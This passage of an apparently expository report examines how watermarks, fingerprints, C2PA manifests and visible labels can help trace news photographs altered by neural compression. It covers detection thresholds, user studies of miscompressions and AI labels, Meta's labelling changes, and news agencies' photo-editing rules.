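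Averages like this can hide small flaws, so Gowal and colleagues also asked people to look for them, collecting 10,000 ratings for each watermark. TrustMark-Q, a variant of an Adobe watermark, did well on the automatic measures but poorly with the human raters. Black-and-white and low-contrast pictures are especially hard to mark invisibly, which is a drawback for news archives.

### False alarms

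A detector that looks for one known 256-bit payload counts how many of the bits it reads match. In an unmarked photograph, each bit should match by chance half the time, so on average 128 will match, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) sets the threshold at 148 matching bits, the lowest number that unmarked photographs reach no more than 1 percent of the time. They reach it about 0.7 percent of the time, so the detector would wrongly flag roughly 7,000 of every million unmarked photographs.

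A higher threshold nearly eliminates such errors. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* requires 75 percent of the bits, or 192, which is eight standard deviations above the average. But a stricter threshold also misses more of the damaged marks. When *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* added heavy noise to pictures marked with Pixel Seal, the decoder read between 61.3 and 73.8 percent of the bits correctly. All of these pictures pass the 148-bit test but would fail the 75 percent test.

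This arithmetic assumes that the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like fair coin flips. Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits usually don't, and set their thresholds by running the detector on real unmarked pictures. They tested SynthID at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which means 1,000 wrong flags per million unmarked photographs.

Reading an unknown ID is harder than checking for a known one, because a single wrong bit can point to the wrong record or to none. After a JPEG save at quality 75, Pixel Seal kept 98.8 percent of its bits, and every picture in the October benchmark passed the test for an expected payload. But if bit errors are independent, all 256 bits will be right in only about one picture in 22 (0.988²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.045). Practical systems therefore use a shorter ID and use the remaining bits for error correction.

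### Fingerprints leave the pixels alone

Fingerprinting software typically reduces a picture to a small, coarse version and turns that into a short code. Small edits barely affect the code, so a resized or recompressed copy still matches. YouTube's Content ID uses this approach to find copyrighted material. Fingerprinting doesn't change the picture, but someone has to store the fingerprint in a database before copies can be matched to it.

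Fingerprints produce more false matches as the database grows. If two unrelated pictures match once in a billion comparisons, about one search in 100 will return a false match in an archive of 10 million pictures. In a database of 10 billion, each search will return about ten. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends that a person review possible matches. It describes fingerprints as useful for manual forensic work but unsuitable for confirming a picture's history with high confidence.

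A fingerprint's tolerance also limits what a match can prove. If a neural codec turns the 48 on a police helmet into a 46, the coarse version of the picture hardly changes, so the fingerprint will still match the original's but won't show that the number is different.

### How a lost record comes back

C2PA's guidance for developers describes how to recover a manifest, using a photojournalist's picture as an example. Applied to the photograph of the police line, the process has five steps:

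1. Before publication, the newsroom's software embeds an ID in the web copy and adds the action "watermarked" to the manifest. It can also record a fingerprint there. A repository run by a group of news organisations keeps a copy of the manifest.
2. A messaging app compresses the picture with a neural codec and discards the manifest. The 48 becomes a 46.
3. The recipient's software finds no manifest, reads the ID from the pixels and sends it to the repository.
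4. The repository returns the manifest. The software computes a new fingerprint and compares it with the recorded one, to make sure that nobody has transferred the watermark from a different picture.
5. The recipient compares the picture with the thumbnail in the manifest.

If the picture has no watermark, the software can search by fingerprint instead. Adobe offers a lookup service for manifests, and its *CAI Soft binding resolution API* explains how to use the service with an ID from a TrustMark watermark.

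The recipient now knows who published the photograph and what the newsroom did to it. But the record ends before the app compressed the image, and the thumbnail is probably too small to help, so the 46 may stay uncorrected even if every step works as intended. The recipient mainly benefits by knowing whom to ask for the original.

Recovery can also expose a false history. If someone replaces the manifest of an old picture of unrest to pass it off as new, a lookup can return the earlier manifest with its earlier timestamp. But recovery can also endanger people, since the earlier manifest may contain a location or name that the photographer later removed. C2PA recommends making soft bindings optional and telling photographers about this risk.

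Young and colleagues would show the public a recovered record only if its hash matches the file exactly. They examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that only 20 justified high confidence. Under their rule, a reader who looked up the compressed police photograph would see no record. The rule is sensible for readers, who might take the record as proof that the number was 46. A picture desk can use the weaker result as a lead, and Young and colleagues also want forensic investigators to have access to such results.

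### Survival under JPEG and neural codecs

Neural compression is a harder test for a watermark than JPEG, because a watermark is made of the kind of faint detail that a neural codec tends to replace. Researchers often test with Cheng2020, a research codec. *WaterFlow* (2025) uses it at quality setting 3 and also tests with a neural codec from 2018. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) uses the same setting on 1,500 pictures, and *ONRW* (2026) compares watermarks under seven neural codecs.

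| Watermark | Compression | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | JPEG, quality 75 | 98.8 percent of bits correct | *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* |
| Pixel Seal | JPEG, quality 50 | detected in every picture, at the 148-bit threshold | *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* |
| Latent sign clamping | JPEG, quality 50 | payload decoded in over 97 percent of pictures | *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework* |
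| Latent sign clamping | Cheng2020, setting 3 | payload decoded in 91.7 percent of pictures | *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework* |
| HiDDeN, DWT-DCT and RivaGAN (older methods) | neural codecs, setting 6 (milder compression) | under 70 percent of bits correct, where guessing gives 50 | *ONRW* |

The same setting can produce files of different sizes with different codecs, so the results can't be matched to the bits per pixel at which Hofer and Böhme counted miscompressions. The tests also used research codecs, so a phone maker would have to repeat them with JPEG AI.

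Part of the 91.7 percent rate is due to Chase decoding, an error-correction technique that tries alternative values for the least certain bits. Without it, the rate was 81.8 percent. The mark also reduced image quality to 28.8 decibels, a typical change of about nine steps per pixel, compared with one for Pixel Seal.

Some older watermarks fail even under ordinary JPEG compression. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) found that methods storing each bit in exact pixel or frequency values failed at quality 50, because JPEG rounds those values. Methods that spread the watermark across the image and measure its overall correlation still worked.

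Developers may not be able to make a watermark withstand a new codec simply by training for it. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) compared a decoder trained on H.264, a conventional video codec, with one trained without compression. At one setting used in training, the H.264 decoder misread 20.3 percent of bits, compared with 10.9 percent for the other. Gowal and colleagues report more encouraging results for Google's SynthID, whose partner version detected 99.98 percent of marked pictures after 30 kinds of everyday change, compared with 90.6 percent for the best competitor.

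Companies' tests of their own products call for some caution, however. In *Pixel Seal* (2025), Microsoft's InvisMark kept over 90 percent of its bits after combined cropping, JPEG compression and a brightness change. In Google's tests of combined changes, InvisMark kept 57 percent. The tests used different pictures and settings, so a newsroom should test a watermark on its own pictures and with its own publishing software.

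Picture editors crop photos every day, so cropping is an especially important test. When the October benchmark cropped images to half their width and height, TrustMark and Meta's Video Seal recovered bits no better than chance. Pixel Seal recovered 82.6 percent of its bits correctly, which is enough to confirm a known payload, but it would get about 45 bits wrong in an unknown one.

### A mark for AI and a pointer to a history

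Watermarks that use the same technique can mean different things. Some, such as the SynthID watermarks Google puts in its AI-generated images, let a detector identify a picture that AI made or changed. Others contain an ID that leads to a manifest, which can describe a genuine photograph, a generated image or a mixture. TrustMark can be used this way.

A real photograph that an app has only compressed should not carry a watermark that marks it as AI-generated. Young and colleagues give the example of a real photograph in which someone makes a trivial change using an AI tool. If a website reads only the watermark, it may present the whole picture as AI-generated. If it also reads the manifest, it can show the original thumbnail and the small area that changed. This distinction matters for ordinary pictures too, because Apple plans to put SynthID on most edited iPhone photographs.

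A false AI flag could cost a photographer a sale and give the people in the picture an excuse to deny what it shows. Young and colleagues, citing Mahsa Alimardani's account of Iran, warn that people already use AI detection results to dismiss authentic material. A false flag in a watermark may also be hard to correct, because watermarks are designed to survive copying. If the watermark instead points to a record in a repository, the repository's owner can add a correction to the record, and every marked copy will lead to it.

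There is no obvious reason why neural compression alone would trigger a watermark detector, which responds to one specific pattern rather than to general traces of a neural network. The greater risk is that an app or phone maker will treat neural compression as an AI edit and deliberately add the watermark.

A watermark could instead carry a neutral code for "compressed by a neural codec", but this would be clumsy. If the app embedded the code before compression, the codec might damage it. If the receiving device embedded it afterwards, it would change the pixels again. Each app that forwarded the picture might add another mark, and Young and colleagues note that repeated watermarking increases detection errors. The notice belongs in the file format or metadata, and a watermark is more useful for finding the picture's history from before the compression.

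### The objection that a watermark alters the evidence

A watermark changes the pixels whose authenticity it is supposed to support, and a picture editor or forensic examiner may object to it for that reason. Gowal and colleagues themselves call watermarks added after an image is made "inherently lossy".

The best approach is to sign and keep the untouched original, and watermark only the published copy. Under C2PA's description of its lookup system, an editing program can add the watermark before it signs, or a separate tool can add it later and sign another manifest. Either way, the photographer can keep the unmarked file that the camera signed. This approach fails if the camera embeds the watermark before it saves the first file, because then no untouched original exists.

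The size of the change matters too. *Pixel Seal* reports that its pattern is concentrated at the edges of objects. Numerals consist largely of edges, but a change of about one brightness step will not turn an 8 into a 6. Marks that change pixels much more need closer scrutiny, as do those made with image generators. *WaterFlow*, for example, embeds its marks with Stable Diffusion, so a newsroom using such a method to vouch for a genuine photograph would be putting it through an image generator.

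An exhibit does not need a watermark, because a cryptographic hash can show that the file is unchanged and a fingerprint can help find other copies. If the only available copy comes from a news website, the examiner should find out whether it has a watermark before running tests that rely on faint statistical traces, which the watermark might disturb.

### Adoption and the JPEG Trust standard

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used AI image generators. Nineteen used some form of machine-readable marking. Twelve used metadata, and only eight used invisible watermarks, five of them on only some images. The survey did not cover cameras, news agencies or messaging apps.

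By October 2025, Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. But a picture desk can read a watermark only if it has the matching detector. Rijsbosch and colleagues had detectors for two systems, Google's and an open-source library, so they could have missed other watermarks.

A common standard could make it easier to identify and interpret a picture's watermark. C2PA keeps a list of approved watermarking and fingerprinting methods for this purpose. JPEG (2026) announced that Part 3 of JPEG Trust, on media asset watermarking, had reached the committee draft stage in January. Its watermarks are meant to signal authenticity, provenance, integrity, intellectual property rights and labels. The uses named in the announcement include labelling AI-generated media, managing rights and tracing sources, but not disclosing neural compression.

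## Captions and visible labels, and what viewers conclude from them

Captions and visible labels reach viewers directly, but even a true label can mislead viewers who take it to mean something else. Whether apps should label neural compression depends on how people react to the changes it makes and on what they conclude from labels in general.

### What 115 people saw in miscompressed pictures

Hofer and Böhme (2026) were the first to ask people outside the research field about miscompressions. In a questionnaire, they asked 115 participants to imagine posting a photograph that went viral and that someone else found on another platform. Each participant compared 12 pairs of pictures, with the original on the left and the received version on the right.

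Six of the received versions contained miscompressions. Of the others, three were JPEGs, two came from neural codecs but contained no miscompression, and one was identical to the original, to check that participants were paying attention. Four groups of participants saw different selections, so the researchers could compare several versions of a scene without showing anyone the same scene twice. The researchers told participants that the study was about distortion in transmission but did not mention neural compression.

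Participants who noticed a difference answered three questions on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly". They rated whether the difference could cause a misunderstanding between sender and recipient, whether they would attribute it to intentional editing, and whether they would attribute it to uncontrolled distortion, such as compression. The 1,380 viewings produced 1,131 ratings.

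After adjustment for differences between scenes and between participants, a miscompression raised both the perceived risk of misunderstanding and the attribution to editing by about one step on the scale, and lowered the attribution to distortion by 0.7 steps. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the spread of the answers, was 0.86 for misunderstanding, 0.78 for editing and 0.64 for distortion. Hofer and Böhme call the first effect large and the other two moderate. JPEG compression had the opposite effect on all three questions, so participants evidently recognised its blocks and blur.

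Participants rated each explanation from 1 ("certainly not") to 6 ("certainly"), so the midpoint is 3.5. The average rating was on the "likely" half of the scale for editing in nine of the 18 miscompressed pictures and for distortion in 16, so the shifts described above don't mean that most viewers suspected editing. Many participants evidently considered both explanations possible. The average ratings, shown in the table, also differed widely between pictures.

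| Picture and change | Noticed a difference | Misunderstanding | Editing | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tattoo: crescent moon becomes full moon | 100% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Bag: purple becomes blue | 98% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Camera lens: 8 becomes 6 | 97% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Paris: people disappear | 86% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Window shades: open ones look closed | 65% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

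The result for the changed digit is surprising, because a wrong numeral is the standard example of a dangerous miscompression. Participants mostly attributed the change to distortion and thought it slightly unlikely to cause a misunderstanding. They may have seen no reason why the number on a lens would matter, and might have worried more about a number on a police officer's helmet.

The Paris picture also scored below the midpoint for misunderstanding, although the story of Cassandre and Tiresias depends on it. Participants saw it at only 512 by 512 pixels, and about one in seven noticed no difference even though the questionnaire stated there was one. The tattoo worried people even in the neurally compressed version, which was meant to be harmless but scored 4.1 for misunderstanding. Viewers and researchers evidently don't always agree about which changes affect meaning.

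The sample and the pictures limit how far these results apply. The participants were German-speaking computer science undergraduates with a median age of 21. Hofer and Böhme chose the pictures by hand and acknowledge that more cases like the window shades would have weakened the averages. They didn't ask which difference each person had noticed, so some ratings may concern a general smoothness rather than the changed detail. 11 percent of participants were also unsure what "misunderstanding" meant.

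Unlike Tiresias, the participants also had the original in front of them. The study's results therefore apply more to disputes that begin when two people compare their copies than to what a recipient would conclude from an altered copy alone. The study didn't test any labels.

### The argument for telling viewers every time

Hofer and Böhme nevertheless conclude that apps should always inform users about neural compression. Their argument has three premises:

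1. Every neurally compressed picture may contain a miscompression.
2. Current technology cannot reliably detect individual miscompressions, so an app cannot label only the affected pictures.
3. People who know that details may have changed are better able to judge how much to trust a picture.

They suggest a label, a visible watermark or a caption, and say that C2PA and JPEG Trust could supply the necessary information.

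The first premise is true, but the risk depends heavily on the bitrate, and viewers can't tell the bitrate from a notice only that an app used neural compression.

The second premise holds for the recipient's device. A check against the original on the sender's device would also miss some errors, but an app could still use that check to decide when to show a stronger warning.

The third premise is the most doubtful, and Hofer and Böhme themselves qualify it with "in principle". There is certainly a gap in people's knowledge, as 67 percent of the study's participants had never heard of neural compression. Only 69 percent had never heard of "virtual image compression", which the questionnaire also listed but which does not exist, so some who recognised the real technique may have been guessing. Thirty-eight percent almost never checked the authenticity of images in private messages from people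 they knew, and only 16 percent did so often or almost always. A notice could reach people who would otherwise suspect nothing, but it helps only if they draw the right conclusion from it.

### What people conclude from an AI label

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested what viewers conclude from labels on AI-generated images. 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union each judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every generated image. For the last group, a third of the images were mislabelled, so some generated images had no label and some human-made ones had one.

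People correctly rejected false claims illustrated with generated images slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9 percent of the time) than when they were not (82.1 percent). But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with generated images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that participants used the label as a hint about whether the claim was true, although it described only how the image was made. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They averaged 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.47 without labels. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to fear that labels do great harm overall, and even less to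 expect them to improve people's judgement.

The third group is the closest match to a genuine photograph with an AI label. Belief in true claims shown with human-made images was not significantly lower in this group than in the group with correct labels. But this result is an average over six pictures, and only two of them were wrongly labeled. A wrong label that lowered belief by six percentage points would have lowered the average by only two, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

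Earlier experiments help explain why labels affect the pictures around them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on the "implied truth effect", in which putting a warning on only some items makes people find the others more credible, even if researchers explain the labelling policy. It also describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written ones. People seem to judge a labelled item partly by comparing it with the unlabelled ones.

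More detailed disclosure doesn't necessarily produce more trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises an experiment with news articles that carried detailed disclosures about the use of AI, human oversight and accountability. Readers said they preferred the detail, and it made them check sources more often, but they reported less trust in the news. A picture desk might consider this a good result, since a warning should encourage readers to check sources, but a publisher might disagree.

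LeeYouk also tested a social media feed in which creators could mark the part of a picture that AI had changed and explain why. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers found the explanations useful and became more aware of partial edits, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust what the picture showed. The study is too small to measure how often this happens.

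Creators have their own reasons to dislike broad labels. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used generative fill to fit pictures to a magazine layout without disclosing it. The creator considered the edits minor and worried that people who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was artificial and scroll past.

### How "Made with AI" landed on real photographs

Meta made this worry come true for many photographers in 2024. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), its labelling policy began with a video of President Biden altered to suggest inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended in February 2024 that the company label misleading altered media instead of removing them. In May, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts when it detected standard signals of AI use in a file or when users declared it.

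Photographers soon found the "Made with AI" label on pictures they had taken with a camera. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests in which removing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative fill triggered the label. Meta explained that retouching tools had written the same signals into files after minor changes. The signal was accurate, since the photographer had used a generative tool, but the label described the whole photograph when only a speck had been changed.

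Meta then replaced the wording with "AI info", which people could tap for an explanation. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* says the new label was meant to cover content made or edited with AI. This removed the false statement but made the label vaguer, because the same two words could now appear on an invented scene or a retouched portrait.

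In September 2024 Meta changed the system again, its second update in three months according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). It moved the notice for edited pictures into a menu. A later Meta help page confirms that content created with AI gets a label on the post, while users have to open the options menu to learn that content was only modified with AI. The page adds that using AI merely to change an image's size or colour can leave a signal in the file.

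Few people look for such explanations. Meta counted over 380 billion on-screen appearances of its "AI info" label on Facebook and over a trillion on Instagram during 29 days in October 2024. Users tapped it or took some other action about 26 million times on Facebook and 60 million times on Instagram, or roughly once for every 15,000 appearances. These figures somewhat overstate how much people ignore the label, because Meta counted a view whenever the app displayed it, and people who already understood it had no need to tap. Even so, a warning that appears only after a tap will reach very few viewers.

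Under Meta's latest rules, creators who fail to disclose realistic AI content will lose reach on Facebook and Instagram, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the rule now covers images as well as video and audio, but not images with minimal edits. Creators can ask for a review if they think Meta has made a mistake.

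A photograph that an app has only compressed would presumably count as minimally edited. But if the app wrote the wrong source type into the file, the 2024 mistake could happen again on a much larger scale and affect photographers who had not chosen to use AI.

### When nearly every picture has the label

Suppose a widely used messaging app adopts a neural codec, and 95 of the next 100 photographs someone receives carry a compression label. If 18 percent of the compressed pictures contain a miscompression, as at the high setting in Hofer and Böhme's dataset, about 17 of the 95 have an altered detail, but the label doesn't show which ones. Most of the altered details won't matter to anyone, so the recipient will soon learn that nothing bad happens when they ignore the label. This is label fatigue, and it would be a reasonable response to a warning that is nearly always present.

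The label would also cast some doubt on the 78 unaffected photographs, though how much is hard to predict. "AI-Generated" is a much stronger statement than "compressed", so a compression label should do less damage than the labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment. The Airbnb result also suggests that the doubt would fade once every picture had the label, because viewers would have no unlabelled pictures to prefer. Labelling every picture may therefore be fairer to photographers than labelling half of them, but it would be a weaker warning for the same reason.

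The five unlabeled pictures could cause more trouble, because viewers might take them for the reliable ones even if one is a generated image whose marks a platform had removed. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61 percent of test uploads with standard signals of AI origin received a label.

A general warning can also help people who want to deny what a picture shows. A police force could answer a photograph of an officer's helmet number by pointing to the app's notice that details may be wrong. The Oversight Board writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that many people already doubt genuine reporting because they have seen so much false material. Hofer and Böhme recognise part of this problem when they write that a labelling system must weigh the abstract risk of a miscompression against material that is certainly artificial and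 may be intended to deceive.

Recording that the app used neural compression still has one benefit despite all these objections. When two people find a difference between copies of a picture, the record gives them an innocent explanation to investigate before they accuse anyone. It is useful even if every picture has one, and it works as well on an information page as on the picture itself. Hofer and Böhme's premises therefore support always making the information available, but they don't justify a permanent label on every photograph.

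A visible notice makes more sense when the risk is high and the viewer is about to rely on a detail. An app could show one when it has used a very low bitrate, or when someone zooms in on text, saves the picture or forwards it. These rules would reduce the number of warnings, but each would miss some errors. For example, a person can misread a number without zooming in.

### Choosing the words

The table gives eight possible labels for the photograph of the police line, in which a messaging app's codec changed the helmet number from 48 to 46. The likely readings are predictions, since neither Hofer and Böhme nor Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the wording of labels about compression.

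| Wording | Likely reading | Suitability for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The picture is probably fake | Poor: it names no process and no consequence |
| AI info | AI was involved somehow | Poor: few people will tap for the explanation |
| Made with AI | No camera recorded the scene | False |
| Edited with AI | Someone chose to change the picture | Misleading: it suggests tampering |
| Enhanced with AI | The picture is clearer than before | Risky: it may increase trust in the 46 |
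| Compressed with AI | The file is smaller | True, but it doesn't say that details may be wrong |
| Compressed automatically. Small details may differ from the original. | The scene is real, but details need care | Good, if there is room |
| Compressed automatically. Check numbers, text and faces against the original. | The same, with something to do about it | Best for a picture desk, especially with a link to the original |

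Participants in the five focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their experiment disagreed about whether minor edits need a label. A few thought that background enhancements and filters didn't, because people had used conventional filters for years without one. Others wanted a label for every AI edit, since it is hard to say when a subtle change affects the meaning. Some proposed separate labels such as "edited with AI" and "enhanced with AI", and one wondered whether this would make the system too complicated.

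Neither "Edited" nor "Enhanced" suits compression. "Edited" would encourage the mistake that participants in the compression study already tended to make. "Enhanced" could lead readers to the opposite mistake of thinking the model had recovered the true number. "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" would be worse, because an earlier study cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people took them as signs of an intention to mislead.

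The word "AI" in the visible text tells ordinary viewers little they can use. It doesn't show which details may have changed, and people tend to read it as a judgement on the whole picture. Leaving it out may look like concealment, but the codec's name can go in the metadata. If regulators or editors require the term, "AI compression may have changed small details" is much better than "AI" alone.

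The reason given for using AI may matter too. LeeYouk describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used them to save money. "Compressed to save data" could sound like a cost-saving excuse, especially from a newspaper, so it may be wiser to leave the reason out. This is a guess, because the study looked at generated images rather than compressed ones, but it would be easy to test.

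A newsroom can use a caption to identify a specific error. If an editor has compared the copy with the original and cannot replace the copy, the caption could read, "The officer's helmet number is 48. Compression changed it to 46 in this copy." This corrects the error without casting doubt on the rest of the photograph, but someone has to notice the problem first. An editor without access to the original can only warn that the number is unconfirmed or leave it out of the story.

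### Letting people see the other version

A label can warn viewers that a detail may be wrong but cannot show them the correct one, so Hofer and Böhme propose that apps let people view the other version of a picture.

**A high-quality copy on request.** The app delivers a small, neurally compressed file by default and fetches a better copy from its server when the recipient zooms in. At the rates in the Paris example, a 12-megapixel photograph takes up 255 kilobytes with the neural codec and 1.9 megabytes as a JPEG. If one recipient in 20 zooms in, the average download is 255 + 1,900/20 = 350 kilobytes, less than a fifth of the JPEG's size. The sender saves no data, however, because the phone still has to upload the large file. The better copy should come from a conventional codec, or at least have a very high bitrate, so that it doesn't contain miscompressions of its own.

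A **view-as-sent** button shows the recipient the picture as it left the sender's phone. Tiresias could have pressed it and seen the people on the lawn. But recipients have to think of pressing it, and nothing in the picture gives them a reason to. Fetching the better copy automatically when the recipient zooms in avoids this problem for small details, but it would not have helped Tiresias if he had looked only at the whole scene.

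View-as-sent also needs a short notice explaining that the codec can cause differences between the two versions. Participants in the user study saw the original beside the received copy, much as they would with this button, and miscompressions made them more inclined to suspect editing. Without the notice, the feature could start the dispute it is meant to settle. This is a good place for the notice because the viewer is looking at the difference it explains.

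**View-as-received** shows the sender what the recipient will get, so the sender can choose a higher quality if something has changed. Cassandre knew how large the crowd was, so she was better placed than anyone to notice that people were missing. Senders will still miss some changes. In the user study, 35 percent of those who compared the two versions of the window shades saw no difference, even though the questionnaire had told them there was one. A photographer sending 40 pictures from a protest will look less carefully than a student in a quiet laboratory.

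People who find a compression error should be able to report it, much as they report harmful content now. Hofer and Böhme suggest that the platform could notify everyone who received the picture, obscure the affected area or substitute a high-quality version. The reports could also help engineers train better codecs. A platform would have to check reports before using them, because someone who dislikes an accurate detail could report it as a compression error.

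All three designs depend on someone keeping the better copy. Hofer and Böhme suggest storing the original on the server for some time so that people can settle later disputes. Storing it longer is more useful but costs more, and may leave a sensitive photograph on a company's server after the sender wants it gone. A picture desk can avoid depending on how long the platform stores the better copy by downloading it the day the picture arrives.

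## What news organisations allow and require

Picture editors wrote their rules on altered photographs to cover retouching, such as cloning and toning, and more recently generative AI. There is no mention of compression in AP's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), Reuters' *Standards & Values*, Getty Images' *Editorial Standards* or the manipulation and AI rules in World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures*. An editor who finds a miscompression therefore has to apply rules written for retouching or generative AI.

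AP (the Associated Press), Reuters and Getty Images supply news pictures to publishers around the world. World Press Photo runs an annual photojournalism contest, and photo agencies often align themselves with its principles, according to The Conversation.

### What photographers may do to a picture

In *Integrity of the Image*, Campbell (2014) found what amounted to a worldwide standard among newsrooms for editing photographs. Respondents accepted limited cropping, toning, colour adjustment, conversion to greyscale, and dodging and burning (lightening and darkening parts of the image). Without exception, they rejected adding or removing content in news and documentary photographs.

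The table compares the four organisations' rules. Its entry on Getty's limits on colour and dust is based on The Conversation's summary. Its entry on Reuters' file rules is based on a message to freelancers quoted in *Reuters raw photos ban worldwide* (2015).

| | AP | Reuters | Getty Images | World Press Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Cropping, normal toning, greyscale, dodging and burning, dust removal | Methods normally used to prepare pictures for editorial use | Minor colour adjustment, removal of dust or red eye | Cropping, dust removal, colour changes that leave the content intact |
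| Banned | Altering any other element, blurring backgrounds, removing red eye | Anything that adds to or detracts from the reality of the image | Extreme changes of colour or light | Adding, moving, distorting or removing people or objects; multiple exposures |
| AI noise reduction and upscaling | Not named | Not named | Banned, except for some retouching of staged portraits | Limited noise reduction, no AI enlarging |
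| Captions | Must disclose manipulation by a source that AP would not allow itself | Must name the source of outside material | Must be accurate and end with a credit | Who, what, where, when and why, plus any influence on the scene |
| Original files | No general demand | Freelancers: camera JPEGs only (2015) | No demand in the standards | Required in the final stages |

Despite this agreement, news organisations differ on some minor edits. AP forbids photographers to remove red eye, the glow that a flash produces in people's pupils, while Getty permits it.

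Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), a US professional body, have more general rules. AFP forbids staging, manipulating or editing pictures "to give a misleading or false picture of events", as quoted by The Conversation. The NPPA considers altering the editorial content of a photograph a breach of its ethical standards, according to its statement on CUNY's *Photo Ethics* page.

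These rules differ in force. AP can dismiss staff who break its rules, and World Press Photo can exclude an entry. The NPPA sets a professional standard, but a newspaper has to adopt that standard before it can discipline anyone for breaking it.

The agencies have written more about generating images with AI than about enhancing them. AP does not let staff use generative AI to add or subtract any element of a photograph (Barrett, *Standards around generative AI*). AP revised its AI guidelines in July 2026, but the uses listed in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) are tasks such as translation, transcription and headline writing. Reuters' editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, told a London conference in March 2026 that the agency generates no pictures with AI, Press Gazette reported. Her statement leaves open what Reuters photographers may do with AI noise filters.

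Reuters's rules were once much more specific. In 2007 they limited noise-reduction plug-ins and banned both sharpening plug-ins and in-camera sharpening, according to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers*. Any phone that sharpens its pictures automatically would break the in-camera rule. The current handbook's phrase about methods "normally used" will not go out of date as quickly, but its meaning changes with ordinary practice. If neural codecs become the normal way to send pictures, someone could argue that the phrase covers them. A picture in which the codec had changed a number would still break Reuters's requirement that images reflect reality.

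### Which file counts as the original

Reuters and World Press Photo have nearly opposite file requirements. In November 2015, Reuters told freelancers they could shoot RAW but should send only pictures that had started as JPEGs in the camera, with minimal processing. RAW files give photographers more freedom in processing, which the agency apparently saw as a risk.

World Press Photo has required original camera files from entries in the later rounds since 2014, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. Under the rules on its *Verification process* page, one RAW frame is enough. A photographer who has only a JPEG must send it as the camera delivered it, with the three frames taken before it and the three after. Phone users must email the unedited picture directly from the phone, with the same number of neighbouring frames. Two independent analysts then compare the originals with the entry,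 and an entrant who cannot supply the files is eliminated. The extra frames presumably make deception harder, since a forger would have to alter seven pictures consistently.

Reuters' request that freelancers not send photos made from RAW data makes sense while cameras save ordinary JPEGs. But if a phone saves its first file with a neural codec, that file may already contain a miscompression. World Press Photo's analysts would then find no difference between the original and the entry. Only the RAW data could reveal the error.

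The World Press Photo contest accepts only single exposures. It bars phone pictures taken in HDR or portrait mode but allows those taken in "standard shooting mode", which on recent iPhones merges several frames by default. The organisers presumably don't mean to exclude every such picture, so in practice they must tolerate some automatic merging that the photographer did not choose.

### The tool test and the result test

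These rules are based on two tests. The tool test covers what software someone used on the picture, and the result test covers whether the content changed.

Getty bans AI-based post-production tools, so compliance depends on which tools a photographer uses. The New York Times set a broader rule of this kind in November 2026, when it told contributing photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments. According to Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*, which cites The Verge, the newspaper feared that AI features could affect pictures without the user realising it. Its photography leaders also warned that the program could attach metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated. Banning a whole program is crude, but photographers can comply without inspecting their images.

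AP, AFP and the NPPA mainly judge processing by the image it produces. This is fairer to photographers whose processing is harmless, but the editor needs an original or other evidence of what the scene looked like.

World Press Photo uses both tests. It bans generative fill and AI enlarging tools, naming Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, because they introduce new information. It accepts noise reduction and automatic adjustments if they neither add information nor remove what the camera captured, and the organisers and the jury decide how much is acceptable. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* says that entrants may not remove details such as small objects, shadows and marks on the body. The organisers exclude entries with such removals, while the jury decides about doubtful colour changes.

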